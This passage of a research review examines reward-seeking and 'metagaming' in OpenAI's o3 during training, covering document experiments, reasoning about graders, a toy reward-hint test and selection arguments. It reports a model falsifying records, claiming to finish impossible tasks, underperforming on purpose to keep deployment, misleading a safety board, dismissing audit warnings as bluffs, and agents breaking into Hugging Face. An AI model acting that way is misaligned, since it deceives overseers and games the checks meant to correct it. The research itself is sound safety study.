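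However, this version did not show a consistent rise during training. When the statement was in the system's or developer's instructions instead, the early checkpoint shifted more than the late one. Højmark and colleagues blame the method, partly because they expected reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking. That argument is somewhat circular, since this is what they set out to test. Their better reason is that a short tag hinting at a hidden test can reverse the result, which makes the method unreliable for ranking models. With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons. Adding the tag changed these figures to −9 and −5.

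The document method has its own uncertainties. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the recipe many times before it worked, so if another model showed no gap, they could not be sure whether it was indifferent to reward or the documents had failed. They usually trained one copy per condition. When they repeated one condition five times, the results ranged only from 82 to 86 percent, but these copies shared most of their documents and were trained with an earlier recipe. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. More capable models may recognize that the documents are invented and hide their reaction.

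### Reasoning about the grader

A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same part of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model when the scenario does not mention scoring or monitoring.

On tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training at this stage had included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test, including where the model's reasoning had not become longer.

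One comparison suggests that this reasoning depends on incentives. The researchers told the model in one version that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, and in another that scoring below the threshold would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where the model could gain by doing badly.

The model did not always act differently when it reasoned more about graders. In another test, it filled in a survey in private and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which could deny it upgrades. Its reasoning about oversight increased during training, but it misled the board about as often at the end as at the start.

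After this stage, o3 went through safety training before its release. The table shows the share of attempts with metagaming in three tests.

| Test | Late reinforcement learning | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

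Falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent in the first test, while deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent in the third. The drop in falsification may mean the model became honest for the right reasons, or that it learned not to write about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which.

Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Confirmed cases made up about 0.01 percent of a sample of recent conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, its programming tool, and about 0.03 percent of the replies in a sample from ChatGPT. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

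### An instruction against a hint of reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on the same o3 checkpoints. The model has to give a number, and a tag in the prompt hints that it will earn a reward for an odd number, which conflicts with the instruction. The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3, even when the researchers reworded the instruction.

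The model ignored the hint when the tag referred to a cost or a loss, but as training went on it increasingly followed tags that mentioned a score or a grade. The late checkpoint worked out a hint written in an obscure programming language of punctuation marks. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned.

Warnings about checks had less effect than one might expect. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain, or when the prompt said that a person would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of these attempts, it concluded that the warning was a bluff. The callers in the fundraising experiment, by contrast, reported suspicious promises more often when audits seemed to have stopped. But an audit cost those callers their bonus, while the prompt did not say that the model would lose any reward for a violation.

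A habit of obeying anything labeled as a reward could also produce this behavior. The experiments with documents are better evidence of foresight because their prompts contained no such label, so the model had to use what it had learned about the grader.

### Selection for models that pursue selection

In Mallen's behavioral selection model, fitness-seekers pursue whatever gets them selected. Redwood Research argues that anyone who takes reward-seekers seriously should also consider other kinds of fitness-seekers, such as systems that seek influence after deployment, because they pose different risks.

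A calculation shows why training might favor fitness-seekers. Suppose a model faces ten kinds of task, each with a grader that rewards something different. A fixed habit scores 1.0 on the one kind it suits and 0.5 on the rest, averaging 0.55. A component that infers what each grader rewards, and is right four times in five, averages 0.9 if it scores 1.0 when right and 0.5 when wrong.

Under the replicator equation with a step size of 1, the ratio of the second component to the first grows by a factor of *e*^0.35, or about 1.42, at each step. If the grader-guessing component starts at one attempt in 1,000, it produces half of them after about 20 steps. A collection of ten habits could earn more reward, but training would have to reinforce each one, and possibly none would work on an eleventh kind of task. Similarly, a sales office that changed its bonus rules every month would favor people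 who study the rules over those who know one trick.

Selection and behavioral change are connected here because selection favors a component that responds to incentives. A model can benefit from thinking about graders without cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the part of o3's training they studied. If that training selected for attention to graders, it may have done so mainly because working out what a test checks also helps a model pass it honestly.

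Commenters on the toy experiment debated which kind of fitness-seeker the late checkpoint might be. One reader argued that it was probably close to an ordinary reward-seeker. The reader reasoned that a system that cared about its influence after deployment would not reveal itself for the sake of an odd number, since developers could then train the behavior away.

One of the post's authors replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers had intended the hint to be used. Developers also rarely retrain a model heavily over such a minor lapse, so even a model with long-term plans would risk little. The author doubted that this model could pursue such plans, but concluded that nobody could tell what kind of reward-seeker it was. The contrastive test cannot resolve this either, because a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants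 it for a later purpose would both follow the grader.

### Guessing what developers want, or imitating people

A model could also side with the grader because it is trying to work out what its developers really want. If a chief executive praises honesty in a memo but pays bonuses for sales, an employee might reasonably conclude that the company cares more about sales. Similarly, a model could treat OpenAI's grader as better evidence of what the company wants than a document about its leaders' opinions.

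This could explain some of the results about honesty. It is less convincing when the grader's preferences conflict with those of users, because users do not design the grader, yet that gap also grew on average during training. In the toy experiment, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after very explicit instructions not to. But in tests it also often reasoned its way into misconduct by supposing that the developer wanted to see whether it was cunning enough, so a mistaken guess about the developer's wishes probably explains some of its behavior.

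Alternatively, the model may only be repeating the way people talk about exams. Its training text includes students guessing what an examiner wants. Reinforcement learning might make such talk more common without making the model act on it. The survey test fits this explanation, but the promise-breaking test does not, because the model's actions in that test changed with its beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. When researchers interfered with that model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. This would not happen if the model's talk about the grader had no influence on its actions.

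Imitation could still affect what the models do. Anthropic trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, which changed how often they hacked, mostly in the first 64 training steps. One document in the o3 experiments shows an engineer replacing loops with list comprehensions because graders reward them. A model might use list comprehensions because the engineer did, rather than because graders reward them.

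But the researchers used equal amounts of text about the grader and its rival, so simple imitation should move the model about equally toward each. Imitation would favor the grader only if something, possibly reinforcement learning, had already made the model more inclined to copy people who work for a grader's approval. Such a model would still change its behavior as soon as its beliefs about the grader changed, so its developers would face much the same problem as with a model that wanted the reward.
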